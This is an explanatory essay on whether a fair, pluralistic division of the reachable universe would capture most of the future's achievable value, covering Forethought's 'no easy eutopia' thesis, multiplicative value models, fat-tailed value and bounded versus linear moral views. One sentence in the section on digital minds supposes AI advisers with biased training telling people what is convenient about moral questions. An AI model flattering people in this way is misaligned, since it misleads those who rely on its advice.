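# Would a fair, pluralistic future capture most of the value that could be achieved?

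## What the question is and how it came to be asked

In a procedurally fair pluralistic future, groups with different values share resources and decisions under rules that favour none of them, without first agreeing on what is good. Philosophers who study the long-term future disagree about how much such a future would be worth. It might be nearly as good as the best one humanity could reach, or only a small fraction as good. Most of the direct work on the question comes from the research institute Forethought, especially from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The stakes are very large because a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about twenty billion galaxies, and whoever divides them up decides what most of their matter will become.

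### A story about dividing the stars

MacAskill gave the hopeful answer in "Afterwards", the short story that closes *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on the moral importance of the far future. Thousands of years from now, two old friends meet on a sparsely populated Earth, and one of them remembers how their world came about. India and China had stepped back from a war, and humanity had jointly developed human-level AI. A campaigner then persuaded everyone to talk before settling space, while they all still lived on one planet.

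People first agree to leave alone any galaxy with even a 1 per cent chance of developing advanced life of its own, which rules out a third of the total. They divide the rest equally among Earth's twelve billion inhabitants, a little more than one galaxy each. A long period of debate and trade, called the Reflection, follows. Specially trained AIs do moral philosophy easily, but people still disagree because no argument convinces everyone. So they trade, and everybody gets more or less what they wanted. The largest group, the Alliance, wants freedom to live in many different ways. The Psychonauts, who think only bliss and the absence of suffering matter, care about quantity and are in no hurry, so they trade for almost half of the most distant galaxies. The smallest group, the Ecologists, stays on Earth and restores it.

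The story is weak evidence, and MacAskill did not offer it as a forecast. The arrangement works because he gave the clusters wants that hardly conflict. One needs a single planet, and another needs remote matter and can wait billions of years for it. Nobody in the story uses threats to get a larger share when the galaxies are divided and traded. The starting rule is also less neutral than it looks, because setting aside a third of the galaxies is a moral decision, and people who would rather fill them with flourishing lives could call it an enormous loss. Still, the story shows how people might get most of what they value without agreeing on who is right.

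In the same book, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be.

### From surviving to flourishing

For years, people who worried about the far future focused mainly on the risk of losing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows this rule distinguishes only between futures that avoid catastrophe and futures that don't. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this approach because people can also change how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided, for instance by postponing irreversible decisions or preventing space from being divided up too early.

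In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) set out a way to calculate how much this matters. Let S be the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then S × F. MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. On these figures, removing all risk of such a loss would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while raising F to its maximum would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

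Now suppose that fair division and free trade alone would raise F to 0.9. With the same S, removing catastrophe adds 0.18 and perfecting the future adds only 0.08, so removing catastrophe becomes the higher priority. Much of the argument for working on the quality of the future therefore depends on how valuable a fair, pluralistic future would be and how likely humanity is to get one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill made the pessimistic half of the case in August 2025, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with war gone and nature restored. They argue that even this future could fall far short of half of what humanity could achieve, because it is tiny compared with what space allows and because a single moral mistake that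 its inhabitants never notice could lose most of the value. Their thesis, "no easy eutopia", is that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great unless people deliberately aim at the good.

Great futures could still be likely even if few possible futures are great, because people might aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are many aeroplanes because engineers aimed to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill open the companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), with this argument, then consider which forces might steer people towards one of these few futures. They doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view and act on it, but are more hopeful that a minority will, and will then bargain with everyone else.

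The central example uses the same scenario as the short story. Most people hold ordinary moral views and would be nearly satisfied with a Common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and therefore as many galaxies as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get everything else, both groups get a future very close to the best they could have had.

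Because of considerations like these, MacAskill raised his estimate from under 1 per cent to about 10, then lowered it slightly after further analysis, to between 5 and 10 per cent. That figure is one author's judgement, and it covers every way the future might go after survival, including dictatorships and drift, so it is not his estimate for a fair, pluralistic future.

### The scale from 0 to 1

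"Half the value" needs a unit, and Forethought's essay on the narrow target takes one from gambles. Extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it, gets the value 0. A best feasible future gets the value 1. That is a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than anyone alive. Every other future F gets its number from a comparison. Find the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future, B, and extinction, E, otherwise. Then

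v(F) = p × v(B) + (1 − p) × v(E) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone who thinks a future is better than that coin flip values it above 0.5, which counts as mostly great. A future above 0.9 counts as near-best, or a eutopia. Futures worse than extinction fall below zero. A dystopia is worth −1 if a coin flip between it and the best feasible future is as good as extinction. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so a step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a step from 0.45 to 0.55.

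The number measures value, not the share of the galaxies put to good use. Whether half the galaxies yield half the value depends on the moral view, and on some views a single star system could yield nearly all of it. "Better" also doesn't mean "to be chosen" here. A person may think the gamble is the better prospect and still think it very wrong for anyone to take such a risk on behalf of everybody else, so people who are not consequentialists can use the scale too.

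The scale makes the pessimistic thesis harder to believe than it first sounds. If Common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, then a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a certainty of Common-sense utopia, since 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.54. Many people will find that hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their thesis is not intuitively obvious on this definition, and they rely on arguments to support it.

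Some moral views do not fit on the scale at all. The construction, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for individual preferences, requires four things of a ranking of prospects:

- completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it;
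- continuity: some gamble between a better and a worse outcome exactly matches any outcome in between.

Someone who finds a world of great art and a world of great kindness incomparable violates completeness. Someone who would accept no chance of extinction, however small, for any improvement in an already good future violates continuity, because no p below 1 would make the gamble acceptable to them. Others reject the idea that outcomes can be good or bad from no particular person's point of view. MacAskill suspects that even they need some substitute for this idea to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

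A larger gap is that *Convergence and Compromise* leaves out the views of people who have no ranking of outcomes that a numerical value could represent. In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this is probably most people today. The omission is awkward for a question about groups getting what they value. A score for how well a future serves the world's Hindus or environmentalists assumes a precision that few of them have, so it describes a tidied-up version of their views.

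### What makes a procedure fair

A future is pluralistic if many groups with conflicting moral views take part in it and none of them is in control. It is procedurally fair if it follows fair rules, and the obvious candidates are giving each person an equal share or one vote. These rules are attractive because people can apply them without knowing whose values are right.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure sure to reach it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, they will cut equal slices. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict all and only the guilty, but even a scrupulous court will sometimes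 convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure, as with the winnings from a series of fair bets.

A defender of equal division could treat it as pure procedural justice, so that any pattern of ownership that free trade produces afterwards is just. Perhaps it is. But to ask how much value the pattern contains is to apply a standard from outside the procedure, and that puts the division of the stars in the same class as the trial. It can be perfectly fair and come out badly. (Fairness may also be part of what makes a future good. MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future intrinsically requires a just or legitimate process.)

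People who disagree about the good have reasons to accept such a procedure anyway. A hedonist and an environmentalist would each like to have everything, but neither can count on winning, and a fight would destroy things both want. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, critics from outside Forethought, build on this reasoning. They argue that people should spend less effort picturing the best end state and more choosing institutions, meaning markets under democratic government. Votes give different groups a say, legislatures work out explicit compromises, and rights keep majorities from overriding minorities. Losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect these institutions to matter more in the far future, when there may be more kinds of agents with more kinds of goals and conflict may do more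 damage.

They judge success differently, though, by comparing the expected value of the available plans. In their example, a well-meaning group's plan to seize power has a 20 per cent chance of reaching half the possible value, so it is worth 10 per cent in expectation. A liberal plan certain to reach 45 per cent is better, although it never reaches half. They would back liberal institutions that achieved only 10 per cent of what is physically possible, provided nothing else did better. That seems right as advice about what to build, but a fair, pluralistic future could be the best plan available and still miss most of the achievable value.

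Not everyone will accept the procedure, either. According to Forethought's essay on the narrow target, some moral views are likely to count any allocation of space as a catastrophe. Some environmentalists, and people whose overriding aim is to prevent suffering, may object to widespread settlement under any rule, in which case an equal share of space would not satisfy them.

### Three readings of "captures most of the value"

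The question does not specify whose standard of value counts. If there is a correct moral view, one can score the future by that view alone. The inhabitants' beliefs then don't directly affect the score, and a dictator with the right values could do better than any fair division.

Alternatively, one can score the future by each group's own values. This gives one score per group, so reaching an overall verdict requires a further rule. It is the natural reading for anyone who thinks of pluralism as a bargain, and the story of the divided stars appeals because every cluster scores well by its own values.

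MacAskill suggests that antirealists, who doubt that there is a correct view, can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. Those preferences may differ from their present ones, and from those of everybody alive when people divide up the galaxies.

The readings give different answers in a small example where a hundred people divide the reachable universe by a fair procedure and then trade. Ninety-seven of them want a Common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, get it, and rate the result at 0.99. The other three split all the remaining galaxies equally. One fills their share with blissful minds, and the other two build shrines, each to a different god. Each of the three thinks that twice the galaxies would be twice as good and sees no value in what the other two have made, so each rates the future at about 0.33.

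Judged by the groups' own values, this outcome scores very well, averaging 0.97 across the hundred people. If the ninety-seven are right about morality, it also scores 0.99 on the correct view. But if the lover of bliss is right, two-thirds of the achievable value is lost, and the satisfaction of the ninety-seven doesn't make up for any of that loss. If a reader concludes, after long reflection, that what matters is vast amounts of some kind of experience that none of the hundred thought to create, they would put the score near zero.

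Forethought's essay on compromise similarly distinguishes between how much most moral views gain from trade and how good the world is afterwards on the correct view. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the value on the correct view is what ultimately matters, and that the gains to the other views are of interest to people who are unsure which view is correct. Nearly everyone is unsure, so scores by each group's own values remain useful, but they should be weighted by confidence in each view rather than by how many people hold it. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in the view of the ninety-seven and 50 per cent confident in that of the lover of bliss should arrive at about 0.66, if the two views' scales are comparable, which is contested.

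### The order of the steps

Once the measure is fixed, an estimate has to start with the case that only a narrow range of futures would be great, because if great futures were easy to reach, a fair division would hardly be needed to reach one. The estimate then has to consider whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources or levels off. This largely determines how much a group loses by getting only a share of the resources, so it has to come before the question of what share each set of values would get.

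Trade and pooling resources can then raise a group's score above what its share alone would achieve. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) starts with an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy, and all would be better off if they switched together from private projects to something everyone values. Threats, bans on what minorities value, and power that still ends up in a few hands can lower scores. The result is a different score for each moral view, and the last step is to weigh those scores without knowing which view is right.

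## Why great futures may be a narrow target

Common-sense utopia is a hard case for pessimists because it has no visible faults. Its people can choose among many groups and cultures, science advances without endangering the world, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Anyone who cares mainly that people can live the lives they want will probably consider it at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view "easygoing liberalism". Someone can hold it and still think the present is bad, just as a person with chronic pain and an otherwise good life may be badly off today even though a single cure would bring their life close to ideal.

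The pessimists' case against Common-sense utopia begins with history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year, which may cancel most or all of what humans have gained. Opponents of abortion, socialists and environmentalists each see a different catastrophe under way. Severe flaws that most people overlook are therefore normal. But this history is weaker evidence against the utopia than it seems, because many of these catastrophes have victims who are suffering or unfree, and the utopia is described as having no such victims. The pessimists need examples of errors that would remain even when everybody is happy and gets what they want.

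### Errors that happy people might not notice

The simplest way a good future might miss most of the achievable value is by staying small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation confined to one solar system. But a bigger society doesn't make anyone who already exists better off, so the inhabitants of a small utopia would have no reason to complain.

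If they decided to grow, they would still have to choose between more lives and better ones. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose the same resources could support ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the small population is worth 1 trillion and the large one 5 trillion, so choosing the small one loses four-fifths of the value. With a critical level of 10, the small population is worth 0.9 trillion and the large one minus 5 trillion. Further reflection may not settle which view is right. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in a forum summary of their essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*,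 there are proofs that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a certain set of conditions that each seem obvious.

Digital minds, if there are any, could come to vastly outnumber biological ones, and society could treat them wrongly in opposite ways. If people own digital minds like any other software, those minds may be far worse off than they could have been, even if none of them suffers. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong however much it enjoys its work. If death is bad in itself, switching off digital minds or heavily altering them could be an enormous loss. But if society gives them full rights, including the vote, they would soon be the majority and end up running most things, because their numbers can grow faster than ours. If something about specifically human values matters, that could lose nearly everything worthwhile. People might make these mistakes because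 they reason badly about morality, because they don't care, or because AI advisers with biased training tell them what is convenient.

The third error concerns what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only the quality of experience counts. Objective-list theorists add things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists think a life goes well when you get what you want. Today the three camps mostly agree about how to help people, since money, health and education serve all three aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and separate widely everywhere else. The theories would disagree much more about what a civilisation that can design minds should do. If it built beings in constant bliss with no friendships and nothing to strive for, an objective-list theorist would see almost no value in them.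 A hedonist would object to filling the galaxies with achievement, love and art, because a tremendous amount of matter that could have supported bliss would be wasted.

The use of space bears most directly on fair pluralism, because the procedure for allocating it can itself be a mistake. The first wave of settlement would take nearly all the resources anyone will ever have, and it could begin within decades if AI speeds up industry. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a tiny number of people may own almost everything. Equal shares avoid that, but without much trade, many galaxies would go to people who have no use for them, waste them or use them to do harm.

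Forethought's essay adds many more candidates, including bans on the most valuable goods, too little diversity among lives, and impatience. An impatient person who discounts the future by 2 per cent a year would value all the years from 2400 onwards combined about as much as six weeks in 2100.

None of these choices is safe on every reasonable moral view, but this doesn't show that the future would lose most of its value on any particular view. The easygoing liberal can deny that size matters, and a hedonist would not object to blissful minds without friends. The list is a reason for concern if you are unsure which view is right, or think that society could settle on the wrong one.

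### If the parts of a good future multiply

A single flaw can remove most of a future's value if the things that make it good multiply rather than add up. Total utilitarians multiply population by average wellbeing, so they see almost no value in a civilisation spread over a billion galaxies if its inhabitants feel almost nothing. People who care less about size may still think a future falls far short if its inhabitants are happy and free but all alike, or happy and diverse but not free.

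Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model. Give a future a score on each of N factors, and let its value be the product:

v = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

A future's value is the product of its scores on N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each score averages ½, and the means of independent scores multiply, so the mean value is (½)^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48.

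One low factor is enough to make the product low, because no factor can exceed 1 and so the product can never exceed the smallest factor. Factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good health, money and friends but also severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the best lives.

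These raw products still need to be rescaled to run from extinction to a best feasible future, which is set at the 99.99th percentile. With five factors, that percentile is about 0.64, and dividing by it raises the mean to about 0.05. The table gives the rescaled results for different numbers of factors.

| Number of factors | Mean value, best feasible future = 1 | Chance of a mostly-great future |
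|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest calling the target narrow if mostly-great futures have less than about a 1 per cent chance when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. The target meets that standard with five factors but not with three, and nobody knows the right number of factors. The essay lists more than a dozen possible errors, but several overlap, and on any one moral view some of them don't matter.

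The uniform distribution is also an assumption, and a pessimistic one, because it makes a future that gets a factor almost entirely wrong as likely as one that gets it almost entirely right. If wealth and better reasoning kept every factor between 0.8 and 1, the mean product of five factors would be 0.59. An easygoing liberal who expects abundance to solve most problems is in effect proposing a distribution like this, which the toy model rules out by assumption.

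The assumption that the factors are independent matters nearly as much. A society that reasons well about digital minds probably reasons well about population ethics too. In the extreme case, all five factors always have the same score, x, and the value of the future is x⁵. MacAskill calculates in a later essay in the series that the mean then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, though no single factor has improved on average. The chance of a mostly-great future rises from 0.6 per cent to about 13 per cent. Such a future is still unlikely, but it is no longer a narrow target by the 1 per cent standard.

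The factors may also substitute for one another. If more happiness can make up for less diversity, part of the value adds instead of multiplying. When the five scores are averaged, more than 60 per cent of futures are mostly great. The pessimistic result therefore depends mainly on the choice to multiply, which Moorhouse and MacAskill support with examples rather than a general argument. Multiplication is convincing for some pairs, such as the number of beings and how well their lives go, but much less so for autonomy and beauty.

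Including futures worse than extinction would make the outlook worse. The model excludes them because every score in it is above zero. But a civilisation that spread suffering minds across the galaxies would be worse than none, and each galaxy it added would make it worse still. Simply allowing negative scores doesn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the series, Moorhouse said that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

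A commenter on the forum summary argued that if value is the product of a great many factors, people who work to improve the future will still leave most of the factors wrong. They might raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, a gain hardly worth having. The commenter thought far more was at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill agreed if there are a hundred factors, but not necessarily if there are five, and added that people could try to improve all the factors together.

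### How much better the best uses of resources are

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument, which doesn't depend on the product model. They consider how much value each possible use of matter and energy would produce per unit of resources. They expect this distribution to have a fat tail, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. On a linear view, each region adds to the total value independently of the rest, so the best future repeats the best arrangement of matter everywhere. That arrangement might be as big as a planet or as small as a sugar cube. A civilisation that fills every galaxy with something a tenth as good would achieve a tenth of the possible value.

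The evidence that value has a fat-tailed distribution is mostly analogy. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries all have fat tails. But these examples concern money, popularity and ways of helping, not how much a life or an experience is worth. The health differences are also smaller than they are often made out to be. Benjamin Todd of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gathered the available datasets in *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness* (2023), and found that the best interventions were about ten times as good as the average one, rather than the 100 or 1,000 times people often assume. Even that is probably an overestimate, because some programmes rank highest as a result of measurement error.

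The evidence about experience is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either would have made the trade. They also cite *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), which proposes that the pleasures and pains open to humans differ in intensity by a factor of at least a hundred. In its pilot survey, 97 adults compared the most intense experience they could recall with the second most intense, and more than half said that the first was at least twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this tentative support. It is no stronger than that, because the answers depend on how people put numbers on memories, and a doubling between the top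 two experiences does not establish a hundredfold difference across the whole range.

In 2026 MacAskill examined the idea again with Guive Assadi, in Forethought's paper against Maxipok, and was more cautious. They tested a stronger claim, that the best uses of resources are on average over a thousand times as efficient as the other uses people are likely to make of them, leaving aside harmful ones. Psychologists have found that the felt strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings follow the same rule, which counts against enormous peaks of pleasure. People's choices also count against them, since few would swap ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by years of nothing much. On the other side, minds did not evolve to maximize joy.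 An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which may be why terrible pain comes so much more easily than intense pleasure. Minds designed for joy might feel it as intensely as we feel pain. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic about the claim.

That verdict weakens the narrow-target thesis less than it might seem to. The paper asked whether nearly every future would be either superb or almost worthless, which would be true if the best uses of resources were a thousand times better than typical ones. But on a linear view, a future falls short of mostly-great if its resources are used, on average, less than half as well as they could be. If the best uses were only ten times better than typical ones, a civilisation of typical uses would score 0.1.

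The argument's weak point is the word "typical". Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but people may still make the rare good ones, just as they build aeroplanes that fly. The relevant uses are the ones people are likely to choose, and some people will be trying to find the best one. In a pluralistic future, those people would have some share of the galaxies and could use it as well as they know how. Depending on the size of that share, the future could capture anywhere from almost none to almost all of the achievable value.

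The "moral power laws" hypothesis is a more extreme version of the fat-tail claim, and it deals with this objection by considering only what people want. According to the hypothesis, moral value follows a power law across all the things humans like and wish to promote, weighted by how strongly they wish it, so a few are many orders of magnitude better than the rest. If our descendants don't come to want those few, they might capture as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the achievable value.

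The reasoning is easiest to follow under hedonism. The 86 billion neurons in one human brain could instead make up the brains of about 430 rats or the nervous systems of a few hundred million nematode worms. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the human arrangement produced the most pleasure, and an even more remarkable one if neurons were the best material. If computers at the physical limit could use matter 10²⁰ times as efficiently as brains to produce pleasure, a universe of contented humans would achieve about 10⁻²⁰ of the value possible for a hedonist. People like human brains and have little interest in computers that only feel bliss, so on this view they would miss nearly all of that value unless someone deliberately built such computers.

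The figure is a guess about an extreme case. Nobody has measured such a distribution, and the best things could be rare without following a power law. The argument is also much weaker for antirealists who judge the future by the preferences they would have after reflection. Humans grew up on Earth and may have no settled preference between a single godlike mind and 10⁴⁰ brief flashes of pleasure, or between the most efficient kind of bliss and a close variant of it. If reflection leaves a person indifferent among these, many different futures are about equally good by that person's values, and the target is broad. But reflection might instead produce strong preferences, since some people who think hard about insect minds reach firm and surprising views about how much insects matter.

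Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a person who is unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat one, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi show that when people average over moral theories, similar reasoning makes the expected value of the best use of resources infinite. If a view on which the best use is a thousand times better outweighs a view on which it is ten times better, then a view with a factor of a hundred thousand outweighs both, and so on without end.

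### Whether the best is the right thing to measure against

The scale would also have a problem if the average value of possible futures had no limit. Another commenter on the forum summary asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 per cent of futures. If most of the expected value lies there, then 1 on the scale is far below the top. Hayden Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that our evidence may support a distribution so heavy-tailed that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. In that case, "the average future is worth 5 per cent of the best" has no clear meaning on views that simply add up value. MacAskill and Assadi assume that any given amount of resources can produce only limited value, because physics seems to limit how much computation, and so how much experience, those resources can support. The fractions in this debate are reliable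 only if similar limits apply to the future as a whole.

Even when the fraction is well defined, a very low score can misleadingly suggest a barren world. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse conceded that the essays have a "missing mood" here, since a future that scores 0.00001 could still be wildly better than the present, and all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. Common-sense utopia could have the same score. The score compares a future with what people could have achieved, and doesn't measure whether its inhabitants have anything to regret.

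Another worry is that measuring futures against the best possible one will lead people to aim for it, and so to act badly. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the general form of this worry in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Gaus (2018) later explained the model as a rugged landscape, where height represents how just a society is and horizontal distance represents how much its arrangements differ from those of the ideal. The highest peak may lie beyond a valley, so a society may have to become less just before it can reach the ideal. People also understand arrangements close to their own fairly well, but distant ones poorly. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes Gaus on "The Choice" between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal.

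A participant in the discussion thread argued that, by the series' own account, humanity will probably miss the narrow target even if it tries to hit it. Society might therefore do better to steer for better waters, like a ship already at sea, than to aim for one particular island. Moorhouse found this partly plausible, since the plan with the greatest chance of a great future could be a desperate gamble, such as centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. But Moorhouse treats making great futures more likely as only a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and even the action with the highest expected value may be wrong. Moorhouse hopes that in practice the two aims mostly call for the same actions, since concentrated power looks bad for both.

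People can often repair injustices close at hand and learn from doing so what a better society would be like. Concentrated power is a harder case, because the product model provides an argument for it. If one person makes all the important decisions, the factors rise and fall together, which raises their average product. MacAskill notes that a single decision-maker could therefore be better in expectation than many, even if that person does somewhat worse on each question. This resembles Gaus's choice, with the fair, pluralistic society as the slope people know and a wise ruler as the distant peak. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but, given the terrible record of centralised power, thinks people should at least investigate it much more thoroughly before acting on it.

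## Whether value keeps growing with resources or levels off

A group that receives a tenth of the galaxies might achieve a tenth of what it wants, or nearly all of it. It depends on how value grows with resources on the group's moral view. Forethought's essay on the narrow target sorts moral views by asking up to three questions about each:

- Is there a limit to how good a world could be? If not, the view is unbounded, and the most important unbounded views are linear: twice the resources, equally well used, yield twice the value.
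- If there is a limit, does it apply to the value of the whole universe, or only to the difference humanity makes?
- If it applies to humanity's difference, how do bad things count? Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling. Separate aggregation applies a limit to each and then adds the results.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a mostly-great future is easy to reach only if the difference humanity makes has a low ceiling and value is aggregated jointly.

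### Views without a ceiling

Total utilitarianism is the standard linear view. Since each region of space adds its value independently, the value of a future is a simple product:

v = (share of the resources used) × (average quality of use, with the best use = 1)

If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation's score is the share of available resources it uses multiplied by how well it uses them, relative to the best possible use. About twenty billion galaxies are within reach, so a civilisation that uses the Milky Way perfectly but expands no further scores one twenty-billionth. A civilisation that uses 70 per cent of the resources 70 per cent as well as possible scores 0.49, just short of the threshold for a mostly great future. If the best uses are far better than typical ones, the second factor will usually be very small.

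In the formula, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that value grows in proportion to resources at the largest scales. A bigger civilisation might get more out of each star through specialisation and trade, but they assume this advantage runs out by the time people are settling whole galaxies. They also assume that nobody else would put the unused galaxies to extremely good use.

Value could also grow faster than resources. Anyone who held this view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner, and hardly anyone finds that plausible. Alternatively, value could grow ever more slowly without reaching a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this case aside because it has most of the problems of both bounded and linear views.

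Some views on which value has no upper limit are still fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose the value of humanity's future grows with log(1 + n), where n is the number of flourishing star systems. There are about 10²² stars within reach, with an average of about 5 × 10¹¹ per galaxy. One perfect galaxy would then achieve 53% of the value possible if every reachable star system flourished, enough to count as mostly great. A Common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve only about 1%.

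### What it costs to have no ceiling

On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. If the best achievable future is worth 1, the utopia is worth at most about 10⁻²², because it occupies one star system. The gamble is worth about 0.00001 × 0.9, which is nearly 10¹⁷ times as much. Many people would deny that the gamble is better, and this is the main intuitive reason for thinking that value has a ceiling.

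Rejecting such gambles is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10 to the power of 50,000 happy years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

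Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to go wrong somewhere along this sequence. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish three possibilities:

- A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of some enormous payoff above any finite payoff for certain.
- A timid theory permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

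Ranking prospects by expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. In the bounded case, if 10 billion happy years are already within a millionth of the maximum value, a longer life can add at most about a millionth to the payoff, which doesn't justify a 0.1 per cent greater risk of getting nothing.

Recklessness has stranger consequences than a preference for long shots. Suppose a lottery pays 2 units of value with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever you won, you would want to swap it for a new ticket. The lottery is better than each of its possible outcomes, and it is hard to see how anything could be. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same problem arises for every reckless theory that accepts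 a weak rule, which is that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. Under similarly weak assumptions, reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

If physics limits how much value matter can produce, the reachable universe can't contain 10 to the power of 50,000 happy years, and these lotteries are impossible. But the choice between Common-sense utopia and the 0.001 per cent gamble involves only futures that humanity might reach, so it remains a problem even if there is such a limit.

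Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, but the simple version fails because any outcome described in enough detail has a tiny probability, and nobody can ignore them all. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues more radically that formal decision theory breaks down when values become huge, and that we can then do without it, as people have for almost all of history. That is reasonable for an individual making everyday choices, but it helps less in comparing futures that differ in size by a factor of 10²², where the values are huge from the start.

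### A ceiling on the value of the universe

The simplest bounded view adds up everyone's wellbeing, as total utilitarians do, and then bends the total:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w₁ is the first person's wellbeing, and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. For the view to match common sense, the ceiling has to be low enough that a Common-sense utopia gets close to it, but high enough that the present world is far below it. If the present world were already near the ceiling, humanity would have little left to gain by surviving.

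A ceiling on value does not necessarily make a modest share of the galaxies enough. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, what other civilisations create counts too, and on leading cosmological theories the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. To see why this matters, call the most good humanity could ever create 1 unit, and let a universe containing x units be worth x ÷ (x + 0.01). If humanity is alone, using all its resources well gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.990, and using half of them well gives 0.5 ÷ 0.51, or 0.980, which is 99 per cent as much value.

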